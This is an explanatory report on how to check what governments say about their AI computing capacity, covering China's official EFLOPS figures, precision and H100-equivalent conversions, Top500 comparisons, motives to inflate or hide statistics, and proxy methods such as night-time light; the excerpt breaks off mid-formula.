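# Checking what governments say about their AI computing power and AI models

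## What governments report about AI, and how a figure can mislead

Training and running an AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which specialised chips in data centres carry out. The capacity of those chips is called "compute", and some governments now publish totals of it. China's series is the best known. Its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the country's "intelligent computing capacity", meaning capacity suited to AI, at 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. Six months earlier the official total was 1,590 EFLOPS, which Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives as 1.59 million PFLOPS (1,000 PFLOPS equal one EFLOPS). TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent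 computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports that the ministry has set a target of 9,800 EFLOPS for 2030, in a plan that also calls for clusters of 100,000 or more AI chips.

Other countries make different kinds of claims. The United States publishes no national total, because private companies own most of the hardware and measure it by different standards. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* cites outside estimates that the United States has 50 to 75 percent of world capacity. Washington's best-known announcement is about money. In January 2025 the White House presented Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. South Korea's claim is about chips, more than 260,000 of which Nvidia said in October 2025 it would supply to the country's government and companies. In Europe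 the claim is "sovereignty", which the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) bases on named public machines with published test scores.

Converting between dollars, chips and EFLOPS requires assumptions about prices and chip models. Even so, China's National Data Administration ranks the country second in the world in computing power. That ranking depends on an estimate for the United States.

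### Speed, precision and the H100-equivalent

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A machine's speed in FLOP/s (often written FLOPS) is how many of these it does per second, which depends on precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. At FP64, or 64 bits, a number carries about sixteen significant digits, which many physical simulations need. AI models can use much less precise numbers, at FP16 or FP8, which the same chip processes faster.

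LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, runs much faster at lower numerical precision. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives its top speed as 2.7 EFLOPS at FP64, 5.4 at FP32, 11 at FP16 and 40.2 for 8-bit whole numbers. A press office could truthfully quote any of these figures as the machine's top speed.

All four are peak speeds, which assume that every arithmetic circuit is always working. Real jobs run slower, by amounts that vary widely. LineShine reached 2.198 EFLOPS, about 80 percent of its FP64 peak, when solving a very large set of equations. On a second test, closer to scientific programs that spend their time moving data, it ran at 0.022 EFLOPS, or about 1 percent of the peak. Utilisation is a separate measure, the share of installed capacity that is doing any work. Xinhua gives 71.4 percent for China's computing facilities but does not say whether that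 means racks filled, chips rented out or chips running.

Analysts who want to add up unlike chips use the H100-equivalent, or H100e. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines it as a chip's peak speed at 8 bits divided by the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. China's 2,185 EFLOPS is an FP16 figure, so the matching H100 speed is the FP16 one, about 989 trillion operations per second:

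- China's total: 2,185 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s
- One H100: 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s
- The first divided by the second: about 2.21 million H100e

The same division turns the 1,590 EFLOPS of December 2025 into 1.61 million H100e and the 2030 target into 9.9 million. (Whether China has chips to match is a question for sales and trade records, which a later section takes up.)

For most AI chips, converting at 16 bits or 8 gives the same result, because their speed doubles when the bits halve, as the H100's does. LineShine's speed nearly quadruples, so it comes out at about 11,100 H100e at 16 bits and 20,300 at 8. The unit also leaves out memory and software. ChinaTalk gives the example of the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export controls. It has about 15 percent of the arithmetic power of the H200, a contemporary Nvidia chip, but its fast memory arguably makes it better than an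 H100 at answering users' requests with a finished model.

### The "6,000 times" story

In April 2026 the ministry announced a total of 1,882 EFLOPS. The Star, in a story from the South China Morning Post, reported that this was more than 6,000 times higher than China's showing on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, and wrote of a possible "dark pool" of compute. Most of the gap is due to neither secrecy nor lying, and The Star also warned that the two numbers are not directly comparable.

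Scientific American's *China's LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* explains that the Top500, published twice a year since 1993, ranks machines by their speed on a program called High-Performance Linpack. The program solves a dense system of linear equations in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic (FP64). The number of operations is about two-thirds of the cube of the number of equations, and dividing it by the time taken gives the speed. LineShine solved 37.6 million equations in as many unknowns, which takes about 3.6 × 10²² operations. At 2.198 EFLOPS, that would take roughly four and a half hours.

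The ministry's total of 1,882 EFLOPS is measured at FP16 precision. The Star estimates that it would be 120 to 230 EFLOPS at the precision the Top500 uses. The 6,000-fold ratio implies that China's listed machines totalled about 0.3 EFLOPS at the time, so the change in precision alone reduces the gap to between 400 and 700 times. This conversion is rough because the effect of precision varies by machine. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that in tests allowing lower precision for part of the work, scores rose by 3.6 times for LineShine and by as much as 24.4 times for a Japanese system.

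The rest of the gap exists because the TOP500 list leaves out many machines. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) puts the worldwide total for its 500 machines at 18.73 EFLOPS in June 2026, up from 14.99 six months earlier. Even the lowest restatement of China's total is several times that. Owners choose whether to enter, and Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) notes that most of the big cloud companies don't. It cites research by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, who found that xAI's private AI system, Colossus, was probably already more powerful than El Capitan, the American government machine that then led the ranking. A similar comparison would make the United States appear to have a "dark pool" too.

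China did withhold some information. Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the TOP500 and wrote the LineShine report, told the South China Morning Post in 2023 that China had stopped submitting details of its most advanced machines amid geopolitical tension and American export controls. In June 2025, the TOP500 listed 46 Chinese machines, down from 63, and none were new. Older computers drop off the list as faster ones arrive, so a country that submits nothing loses entries even if it keeps building supercomputers.

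Then, in June 2026, China entered LineShine and took first place. Repeating the April calculation with the June figures gives a ratio below 1,000, since LineShine alone scores 2.198 EFLOPS against an official total of 2,185. This one submission cut the ratio by more than five-sixths, but the supposed dark pool did not shrink, because the official total had grown by about 300 EFLOPS since April, far more than LineShine added to the list. The submission also provided no information about China's AI chips, because LineShine has none. TOP500 (2026) reported no other big Chinese system in November.

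### Four ways a figure misleads

A difference in units makes China's AI computing power appear to grow eightfold in three months, a rise too fast to be real and easily mistaken for fraud. The National Data Administration's annual "Digital China" report, *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), put the country's total compute of every kind at 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, counted at FP32. AI capacity made up 90 EFLOPS of that, according to a summary of the national data survey that the Changzhi government posted. Three months later, the ministry's AI figure was 748 EFLOPS, as Digital China Summit (2025) reported.

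The likely explanation is a switch to FP16. Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, gives FP16 as the basis for the figure of 1,590 EFLOPS in December 2025. Xinhua's *赋能千行百业 开启未来新篇* (2026) gives the same basis for 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026 and reports a rise of 177 percent on the year. That growth rate implies about 789 EFLOPS in June 2025, a plausible rise from 748 in March. The summit's report also called the 748 "35%" of all Chinese compute. Taken literally, this implies a total above 2,100 EFLOPS, more than seven times the figure for the previous December. Most probably, the percentage was calculated in the old unit, while the 748 was measured in the new one.

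Such a switch can make a country seem to have far exceeded its target. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) set a goal of more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025, with 35 percent of it, or about 105 EFLOPS, for AI. China reported 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, which looks like about fifteen times the AI goal.

A computing total also depends on which equipment it counts. The *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) from CAICT, a think tank under the ministry, gives totals for 2021 of 140 EFLOPS for computing infrastructure and 202 EFLOPS for computing equipment as a whole. CAICT estimates the servers' share by multiplying the number shipped in each of the last six years by their average speed, then adding the results. The sum therefore includes servers from those years that have broken or were never installed,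 and excludes older ones that are still running. Officials also gave two totals for the same day in June 2026. The ministry's was 2,185 EFLOPS, while Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the director of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2,400 at an industry fair, about 10 percent more.

**A total can combine computing centres that do not work together.** Ten centres of 0.1 EFLOPS each add up to 1 EFLOPS, but they cannot do everything that a single 1 EFLOPS centre can. Chips exchange data constantly during training, and slow links leave them waiting, as the research group Epoch AI explains; Nvidia's links are more than ten times faster than the standard connection used with Huawei's Ascend 910C, a leading Chinese AI chip. Training a large base model takes a cluster of around 10,000 high-end chips, while much smaller centres can train small models or run finished ones, according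 to CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025), a study of AI computing centres. The same study found that actual use varied widely between centres, and it singled out those led by local governments as not yet delivering all they could.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued the opposite in an interview, saying that a country with weaker chips can simply use more of them because AI work can run in parallel. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* disputes this. His argument is reasonable for work that splits into separate jobs, such as answering millions of users, but much weaker for one large training run, where the links between chips matter. China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerators (AI chips) each in June 2026, but the national total for computing power does not show how much capacity they hold. Beijing also cannot direct all of the national capacity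 at will. At the end of 2025, a national platform could schedule work on 110 EFLOPS, about 7 percent of the 1,590 EFLOPS then reported.

Some wrong figures are **honest errors**. Fox Business' *Computer wars heat up as Chinese supercomputer tops all US machines* reported that LineShine runs on over 13 million CPUs, but that is the number of cores. The list gives 13,789,440 cores, and each processor has 304, which makes 45,360 processors. Experts make mistakes too. Dongarra's report gives 13,698,720 cores in its closing table, although multiplying the table's 22,680 nodes by its 608 cores per node gives the official number. Nobody gains from a mistake like that, and simple multiplication reveals it.

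A **deliberate falsehood** is a figure that the reporter knows is wrong. To establish one, an investigator has to show that the figure is false under its own definition and that the reporter knew this. A gap between two figures doesn't prove either point, and neither does a lack of outside confirmation. For example, when Chinese officials spoke of a 2-EFLOPS machine in Shenzhen, Jon Peddie Research (2026) rightly noted that no benchmark supported the number. The machine, LineShine, later exceeded 2 EFLOPS on a benchmark.

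An accurate figure can still mislead. Associated Press (2026) describes the Top500 as a list "sometimes viewed as a measure of a nation's technological prowess", and Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that Beijing hoped LineShine's rank would convince the world that export controls are useless, as long as nobody looked at the details. If Goodrich is right about the motive, the score is still accurate, and readers can avoid being misled by looking at the details.

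### Correctness, completeness and the five criteria

Nuclear inspectors check a declaration, meaning a formal statement by a state or company of what it owns or does, for correctness and completeness. It is correct if what it declares is true, and complete if it declares everything it should. Inflation usually makes a declaration incorrect, while concealment usually makes it incomplete, and evidence for one quality may be useless for the other. For example, the Top500 is good evidence of LineShine's speed but no evidence that China lacks a faster machine.

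The ministry's national survey raises questions of both correctness and completeness. According to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025), a notice to companies in the city, operators use an online register to enter each of their centres that has more than 100 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts. The survey's correctness therefore depends on what operators enter, and its completeness on whether they all register. It excludes smaller centres by design.

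Methods for checking such figures can establish different things, so the following sections apply the same five criteria to each method. The table applies these criteria to the Top500 test as a trial.

| Criterion | Question | The Top500 test |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from the reporter | Does the evidence come from a source that the reporting government does not control? | Only partly: the machine's operator runs the test |
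| Cost of faking | What would a government have to build, spend or risk to defeat the check? | High for a gross exaggeration, since the score has to fit the processors, peak speed and power draw |
| Size of error | How far can the answer stray from the truth when nobody cheats? | Small for one machine, unlimited for a country |
| Direction detected | Does the check catch inflation, hiding or both? | Inflation of a listed machine's speed; no hiding |
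| Cooperation needed | What access or data must the government or company provide? | Full cooperation: the owner has to enter |

An estimate can reveal a false figure only if the estimate's error is small relative to the falsehood. Someone using an estimate that could be wrong by half could not tell 2,185 EFLOPS from 2,400, but could catch a government that had multiplied its total by ten.

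## Why governments inflate or hide AI progress

A government that publishes a false figure gains if people believe it and loses if they find out. Wallace (2014), in *Juking the Stats?*, expects officials to falsify a number when the gain exceeds the expected cost, which is the chance of exposure multiplied by the damage exposure would do. Falsifying therefore pays when

G > p × C

where G is the gain from being believed, p is the chance of exposure and C is the cost of exposure. For a government, that cost includes lost investment and future statistics that nobody trusts. For a local official it may be a reprimand, a lost promotion or arrest.

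The same state can have reasons to boast to one audience and conceal from another. Suppose a country has AI chips equal to 1 million H100e, and smugglers supplied 200,000 of those. It tells foreign investors that it has 1.5 million. It tells the country whose export controls it is evading that it has only the 800,000 it bought legally. With invented gains and costs, both lies pay:

| | Boast to investors | Concealment from the exporting country |
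|---|---|---|
| H100e claimed (true figure: 1 million) | 1.5 million | 0.8 million |
| Gain if believed (G) | $10 billion | $12 billion |
| Chance of exposure (p) | 20% | 30% |
| Cost of exposure (C) | $30 billion | $25 billion |
| Expected cost (p × C) | $6 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Gain minus expected cost | $4 billion | $4.5 billion |

Outside checks raise the chance of exposure. The boast stops being worthwhile once that chance passes 33 percent (10 divided by 30), but hiding the smuggled chips remains worthwhile until it passes 48 percent (12 divided by 25). A method that exposed either lie 40 percent of the time would therefore deter the boast but not the concealment.

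The two lies also conflict, because export control officials can read what the country tells investors. If the claim of 1.5 million made them search harder and raised the chance of finding the smuggled chips from 30 to 50 percent, hiding the chips would have an expected cost of $12.5 billion, more than the gain. The state would then do better to drop the inflated claim, or to publish one large total with no breakdown by chip, which would impress investors but give officials little evidence of smuggling.

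Wallace expects more falsification in autocracies, because elections and a free press make exposure more likely in democracies, and Martinez's work with satellite images supports him. But democratic governments can also gain from falsification. Chan, Frey and colleagues (2019), in *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting*, compared official growth with the growth implied by night-time lights in 132 countries between 1992 and 2008. An overstatement of about 1 percent preceded a rise of about 0.5 percent in the share of people intending to vote for the government, but only in democracies. They interpret the gap between the two growth rates as manipulation. However, voters could also be responding to real growth that satellites miss, so the gap doesn't prove manipulation.

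### Motives and the figures they would distort

A prestige incentive is a gain in status, at home or abroad, from appearing more advanced than one is. It is only one of several motives, and each would distort different AI figures:

| Motive | Direction | AI figures most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Inflate | National compute total, world rank, benchmark scores |
| Attracting investment | Inflate | Installed capacity, utilisation, planned spending |
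| Recruiting allies | Inflate | Model capabilities, number of chips available to partners |
| Deterring a rival | Inflate | Military AI capabilities, size of the largest cluster |
| Showing that sanctions fail | Inflate | Output and speed of domestic chips |
| Avoiding new sanctions | Hide | Military users, domestic chip output, names of suppliers |
| Protecting illicit supply | Hide | Number, model and location of foreign chips |
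| Keeping surprise | Hide | Capabilities of unreleased models, size of training runs |
| Not provoking a rival | Hide | Growth of compute, military spending on AI |

Domestic chip output appears in both halves of the table. A government under sanctions may want to exaggerate its output to convince the other side that the sanctions are pointless, or to understate it so that the other side doesn't extend the sanctions to chipmaking tools. An investigator who knows that a government has a motive to lie therefore can't tell from that alone whether its figure is too high or too low.

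Companies share many of these motives, especially national champions, which are companies that a government backs to represent the country in an industry. The government may repeat such a company's boasts as national achievements.

Governments have both shown off and hidden their weapons programmes. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 as demonstrations that could deter a rival. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme in closed cities that most maps left out. South Africa began a secret nuclear programme in 1971, assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990. Its refusal to admit international inspectors made the United States suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to it.

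### How rivals respond to what they know

In a mathematical model built by Emery-Xu and colleagues, accurate information about a rival sometimes makes a race more dangerous. Two states race to develop a dangerous technology, such as a powerful AI system. Each starts with a research capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s.

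The winner puts the technology to use. This is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival wins safely, the state gets 1 − η, where η stands for enmity. The more hostile the two states are, the less each values the other's success.

Luck also matters, so the better performer does not always win. State i beats state j with probability

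P(i wins) = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

where m is "decisiveness", or how much a small lead counts. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, and 88 percent of the time if m is 10.

If both states know their own and each other's capabilities, the danger depends on the gap between them. A narrow gap tempts both to cut corners on safety, but when the gap is wide, the laggard gains little by doing so and the leader has no need to. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety equals the gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a gap of 0.09 gives a 90 percent chance of disaster, a gap of 0.45 gives 50 percent, and a gap of 0.9 gives none.

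If each state knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak states, which assume that their rivals are probably ahead and cut safety to compensate. Strong states can be more careful. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. They associate low decisiveness with early research, when nobody is sure what will work, and high decisiveness with the last stages of a race. On this account, revealing AI capabilities would do the most good early on and could do harm once two rivals were close to the finish.

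Historical cases illustrate the model. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States saw that it was close behind, gave its own delayed satellite project priority and launched a satellite four months later. Soviet boasts about missiles led the United States to believe it was behind and build faster, which was not the result Moscow wanted. Some of the cases fit the model only loosely. South Africa serves as an example of a state close to a capable leader, but with six bombs it was very far behind the superpowers.

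The model also leaves out lying. It takes what each state knows as given, so neither can choose what to reveal or publish a false figure. Its results suggest that a false figure could be dangerous, because a state that exaggerates may persuade its rival that the race is close when it is not.

In other models, the gap between leader and laggard has a different effect. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the same work as finding that a larger gap increases the risk between bitter enemies. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* considers a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Whether the pact can prevent a race depends partly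 on the size of the gap, and the two sides would find it hard to agree on that if either had falsified its figures.

### Officials who report on their own performance

A false national figure can start with a local official, without anyone in the capital ordering it. Nian (2023), in *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation*, explains that junior officials have a reason to manipulate information when their careers depend on it and their superiors can't observe it well. Nian considers the problem severe in China, where superiors judge local leaders largely by economic growth and have little else, such as critical press coverage, to check their reports against.

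The worst case came during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to transform Chinese industry and farming. Local officials exaggerated their harvests and their superiors exaggerated them further, until the reported grain output for 1958 was 50 percent above the real one, according to Chan and colleagues. The state then took its usual share of the reported harvest. If farmers grow 100 tonnes and officials report 150, a 20 percent levy takes 30 tonnes, or 30 percent of the real crop. About 30 million people died in the famine that followed.

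People can also be punished for telling the truth, which the simple formula leaves out. Stalin claimed that the Soviet Union had 168 million people, but the 1937 census counted 162 million. He had census officials shot or sent to Siberia, and the next census, in 1939, reported 171 million.

Wallace looked for subtler manipulation in modern China. He reasoned that officials would most want to report high growth around a change of provincial leadership, when an outgoing leader hopes for promotion and a new one wants to show results. They would have less reason to alter electricity figures, which attract little attention. For each of 30 provinces in each year from 2000 to 2009, he subtracted growth in electricity consumption from reported GDP growth. He then compared years when the province's party secretary or governor changed with years when neither did, allowing for industrial growth, income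 and the size of the service sector.

The difference was about 1 percentage point larger in years of leadership turnover, and 1 to 1.5 points larger in the quarterly data. The annual estimate has a standard error of about half a point, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 2 points. A change of leader might also affect the real economy in ways that Wallace's controls miss, and he says only that the pattern is consistent with manipulation. Good Authority's *China inflates its GDP statistics* adds that unreliable figures around turnovers don't necessarily mean a bias over the longer run.

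Officials' own admissions are stronger evidence. Shapiro, an analyst at Geopolitical Futures, reports that officials in Liaoning admitted inflating the province's growth, Inner Mongolia and Tianjin later admitted manipulating data, and officials in Heilongjiang and Jilin admitted falsifying foreign investment figures. Leaders in Beijing do have other sources of information, however. In *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems*, Jiang and Wallace (2017) found that informal channels can substitute for formal reports within the Chinese state.

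### Provinces competing to build AI centres

Computing power is another number for Chinese local officials to compete over. Under "Eastern Data, Western Compute", the central government has tried to move data centres inland, where land and renewable energy are plentiful. In 2022 the east had 80 percent of China's compute, while the west had 70 percent of the country's renewable energy, according to ChinaTalk's *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*. Planners chose eight hubs, four in remote areas (Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia) and four around Beijing, Shanghai, the Guangdong cities, and Chengdu and Chongqing.

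The economic case was weaker than it looked. Planners argued that electricity can make up 70 percent of a data centre's operating costs, but ChinaTalk estimates that electricity is only about 5 percent of the total cost of a large AI centre over three years, because chips and construction cost much more. Most new capacity went to the outskirts of rich eastern cities.

Poorer provinces rushed to build anyway. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* describes local officials who saw the plan as a way to attract investment and improve their political standing. Shaanxi was not a hub but hoped to become one, so it built 22 large data centres and three industrial parks. By late 2024 China had nearly 150 AI computing centres in operation and almost 400 more planned or under construction. Xi Jinping, China's leader, publicly asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power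 and new-energy vehicles.

Cities advertise how much computing power they have. Lian (2026) reports that Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has more than 125 EFLOPS, 96 percent of it for AI, and ranks first in the country on an index of green computing. The city calls itself China's "cloud valley" and aims to become the "world computing valley". It sets aside 128 million yuan a year to support the industry, including 50 million in vouchers for buying compute. National reports that compare provinces, such as CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), encourage rivalry between local governments.

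Local figures can also combine existing computing capacity with capacity that has not been built yet. CAICT's 2025 study of AI computing centres lists more than 62 EFLOPS "built and under construction" for Shenzhen and 100 EFLOPS of existing capacity for Shanghai. Shenzhen's figure is accurate as labelled, but adding it to Shanghai's would overstate how much capacity was running.

These examples show overbuilding and generous definitions, but not that any local government falsified its computing total. A centre with few customers still contains real chips, so it is honest to count them in the national total, even though the centre adds little to the work China's AI companies can do.

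Utilisation figures may be more tempting to falsify. According to The Strategist, Beijing wants every data centre to reach at least 60 percent utilisation and forbids new large ones in cities where existing centres run below 50 percent. A mayor who wants to build therefore has a reason to report high use. Xinhua reported the ministry's national figure as 71.4 percent, while some western centres run at only 20 to 30 percent. Both can be correct, since some centres can fall far below the national average.

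### Pressure on an international ranking

A ranking can be wrong even when no government submits a false number. The World Bank used to publish *Doing Business*, which ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. The Bank hired outside lawyers to find out why staff had altered some of the data. Their report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), reconstructs what happened from 80,000 documents and more than three dozen interviews.

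In October 2017, the World Bank's finished Doing Business report ranked China 85th, down from 78th. China's score had improved, but the scores of countries near it had improved more. Chinese officials had complained repeatedly that the ranking did not reflect their reforms, and the Bank was negotiating with China and other members for more capital. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked staff how adding Hong Kong's data to China's would change its rank, and staff found that China would have risen to 70th.

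Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected that idea for political reasons. Staff next considered counting only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores, but the same rule would have helped other countries too. Finally, they changed three data points where they thought they could defend a more generous judgement. For instance, they gave China more credit for a secured lending law that experts disagreed about. The changes raised China's score by nearly one point, which returned China to 78th place.

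Machen and colleagues concluded that the changes resulted from pressure by Kim's aides and by Georgieva. They found no proof that Kim had ordered any of the changes, and said their findings did not imply misconduct by Chinese officials. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role (IMF, 2021). Kurtenbach (2021) reported in *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated* that the fund's board kept her on and said its review "did not conclusively demonstrate" improper conduct.

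The altered World Bank data helped some countries and hurt others. Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reports that Saudi Arabia should not have been named the most improved economy in the 2020 edition, and that Azerbaijan should have been among the top ten. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice at the time, and Machen and colleagues think this was probably part of the motive.

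The World Bank says staff reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, more than two and a half years after the changes to China's data. Many had feared for their jobs. The Bank later abandoned the ranking. An international ranking of AI power would face similar pressure, because its compilers would have to decide how much weight to give chips, models and spending, and a small change in the weights could move a country several places.

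### Reasons to report accurately

Governments need accurate figures for their own use. China plans to spend 3.8 trillion yuan on information infrastructure by the end of 2030, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Planners who believed inflated totals would put some of that money in the wrong places. In September 2026 the industry ministry announced that it could monitor computing power nationwide. If this works as described, local officials will find it harder to mislead Beijing, although outsiders will still depend on what Beijing decides to publish.

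Customers and investors can also discourage exaggeration. A company that rents chips soon finds out if they don't exist or run much slower than the operator promised.

Chinese state bodies have published plenty of unflattering information about AI centres. ChinaTalk reports that the state-run newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* described a half-empty centre in one western city and criticised construction "divorced from actual needs". CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, warned local governments against all rushing to build at once and producing low-quality, duplicate centres.

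The ministry's figures are also consistent. The growth rate it announced in 2026 implies about 789 EFLOPS for June 2025, and CAICT had already published 788 for that month. This counts against careless fabrication, but it is only modest evidence that the figures are real, because someone inventing them could have kept them consistent too.

Economic statistics offer a stronger precedent. Wallace notes that China's 2004 economic census showed that the growth rates provinces had reported were roughly right on average, even though provincial GDP figures regularly added up to more than the national figure, which suggested that the provinces were exaggerating. Economists disagree about why. The provinces may have exaggerated by about as much as they undercounted the fast-growing service sector, which is hard to measure.

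Some official figures are too low. Around 2000, Chinese officials under-reported coal use after the government ordered small mines to close for safety reasons. Poor countries may understate their wealth to qualify for cheap loans, and Soviet managers underestimated demand for their products so that shortages would bring them bribes. Marginal Revolution's *Can you trust Chinese government statistics?* (2014) argues that Chinese statistics have many problems and are not simply overestimates. Official compute figures could also be too low. For example, a Chinese company that owned smuggled Nvidia chips would have a good reason to leave them off the ministry's register.

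## Predicting a statistic from physical signals

A growing economy usually burns more electricity, moves more freight and lights more streets. A government can publish any growth rate it likes, but making all of those match would be far harder. Economists have used this to check official statistics in three steps:

1. Find a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that moves with the statistic and that the reporting government does not control.
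2. Estimate the normal relation between the two, using cases where the statistic is probably honest.
3. Look for reports that depart from this relation, and see whether the gap widens when the reporter has more to gain.

Motives matter because a gap between a statistic and its proxy can have an innocent cause. If a country moves from steelmaking to software, its GDP will grow faster than its electricity use without anyone lying. But that kind of shift wouldn't normally speed up just before an election. Wallace used the same reasoning to compare GDP and electricity around changes of provincial leadership in China.

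### Night-time light and the GDP of autocracies

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, applied the method to most of the world, using light at night as the proxy. American military weather satellites recorded the light from 1992 to 2013. Government scientists removed clouds, snow and forest fires from the images and gave each pixel, about one square kilometre at the equator, a brightness from 0 to 63. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, Martinez combined the average brightness of each of 184 countries with GDP figures from the World Bank and ratings of political freedom from the American organisation Freedom House.

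The main regression has this form:

ln(GDPᵢₜ) = β·ln(lightᵢₜ) + γ·Aᵢₜ + δ·Aᵢₜ·ln(lightᵢₜ) + cᵢ + yₜ + error

Here i is the country, t is the year and A measures how autocratic the country is, for example from 0 (full democracy) to 1 (full autocracy). The term cᵢ absorbs permanent differences between countries, and yₜ absorbs anything that affects all countries in one year, such as a new satellite. Because GDP and light are in logarithms, β is an elasticity, the percentage by which a full democracy's GDP rises when its light rises by 1 percent. For a full autocracy the elasticity is β + δ.

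Martinez found that δ is positive, so the same growth in light goes with higher reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. If true growth depends on light in the same way everywhere, and autocracies multiply their true growth by 1 + σ before they report it, then their elasticity is β(1 + σ) and the exaggeration σ equals δ divided by β. If β is 0.3 and light grows by 10 percent, a democracy reports growth of 3 percent, and an autocracy with a σ of 0.35 reports 4.05 percent.

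Martinez estimates the exaggeration at about 35 percent, which turns true growth of 4 percent into reported growth of 5.4 percent. After ten years at these rates, the economy has grown by 48 percent but the official figures show 69 percent, which overstates its size by 14 percent.

An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez 2017), covered 179 countries up to 2008 and found less exaggeration. It estimated that official growth in the most autocratic countries was 1.15 to 1.3 times the true rate, so a true 4 percent would be reported as 4.6 to 5.2 percent. *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth* (Magee and Doces 2015) also compared official growth with night-time light, and estimated that dictatorships overstate yearly growth by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Martinez's later estimate adds 1.4 points to a true 4 percent, which is near the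 top of that range. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because all three estimates depend on satellite records of light and are affected by the same faults in those records.

Martinez thought the earlier work had trouble separating lies from other differences between regimes. For example, autocracies might connect homes to the electricity grid at a different rate from democracies with the same income. The 2017 version therefore tests many other explanations. Differences in the mix of industries, the growth of cities, access to electricity, income and the quality of statistical offices did not explain the steeper slope. Neither did changes of satellite or the upper limit of 63 on pixel brightness scores.

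The tests of motive are more persuasive. The gap between autocracies and democracies was larger in years of low growth and in the year before an election. It also depended on eligibility for foreign aid. The World Bank gives grants and cheap loans only to countries whose income is below a threshold, which discourages those countries from exaggerating. Among countries that started below the threshold, the gap appeared only after they passed it and lost eligibility.

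When Martinez split GDP into its parts, the gap appeared in investment and government spending, where statisticians rely on the government's own figures. It did not appear in private consumption, exports or imports, which are partly checked against household surveys and trading partners' data. There was also no gap among countries that had signed up to a demanding International Monetary Fund standard for publishing data, although this may be because honest governments are more willing to sign.

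Correcting for the exaggeration changes which countries seem to have grown fastest. Of the 20 countries with the fastest official growth from 1992 to 2008, Freedom House classed only four as free. After the correction, nine of the top 20 were free. China's economy officially grew to about 3.3 times its original size over the period, and the correction reduces that to a little under 2.5 times.

### What the satellites miss

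Light at night is a rough measure of economic activity. *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (Gibson, Kim and Li, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers lit up dark wilderness with banks of 1,000-watt lamps, of the kind used in large warehouses. Satellites detected the lamps on only half of the nights. The paper also gives the example of a diner in Iowa that stays open until nine because local farmers have more money, and puts a few lit tables outside. GDP rises, but a satellite that passes in the middle of the night detects no extra light.

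Satellites detect economic growth better when it creates new suburbs than when it brightens places that were already lit. In 3,109 American counties between 2012 and 2019, a 1 percent increase in lit area went with 0.27 percent more GDP, while a 1 percent increase in the brightness of already lit places went with only 0.03 percent more. These figures come from a newer and more accurate sensor than the one Martinez used. The older satellites drifted in their orbits, so they passed over at different hours as they aged, and their sensitivity changed without anyone recording it.

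Random errors of this sort flatten the slope that a regression finds. In a simple regression,

estimated slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

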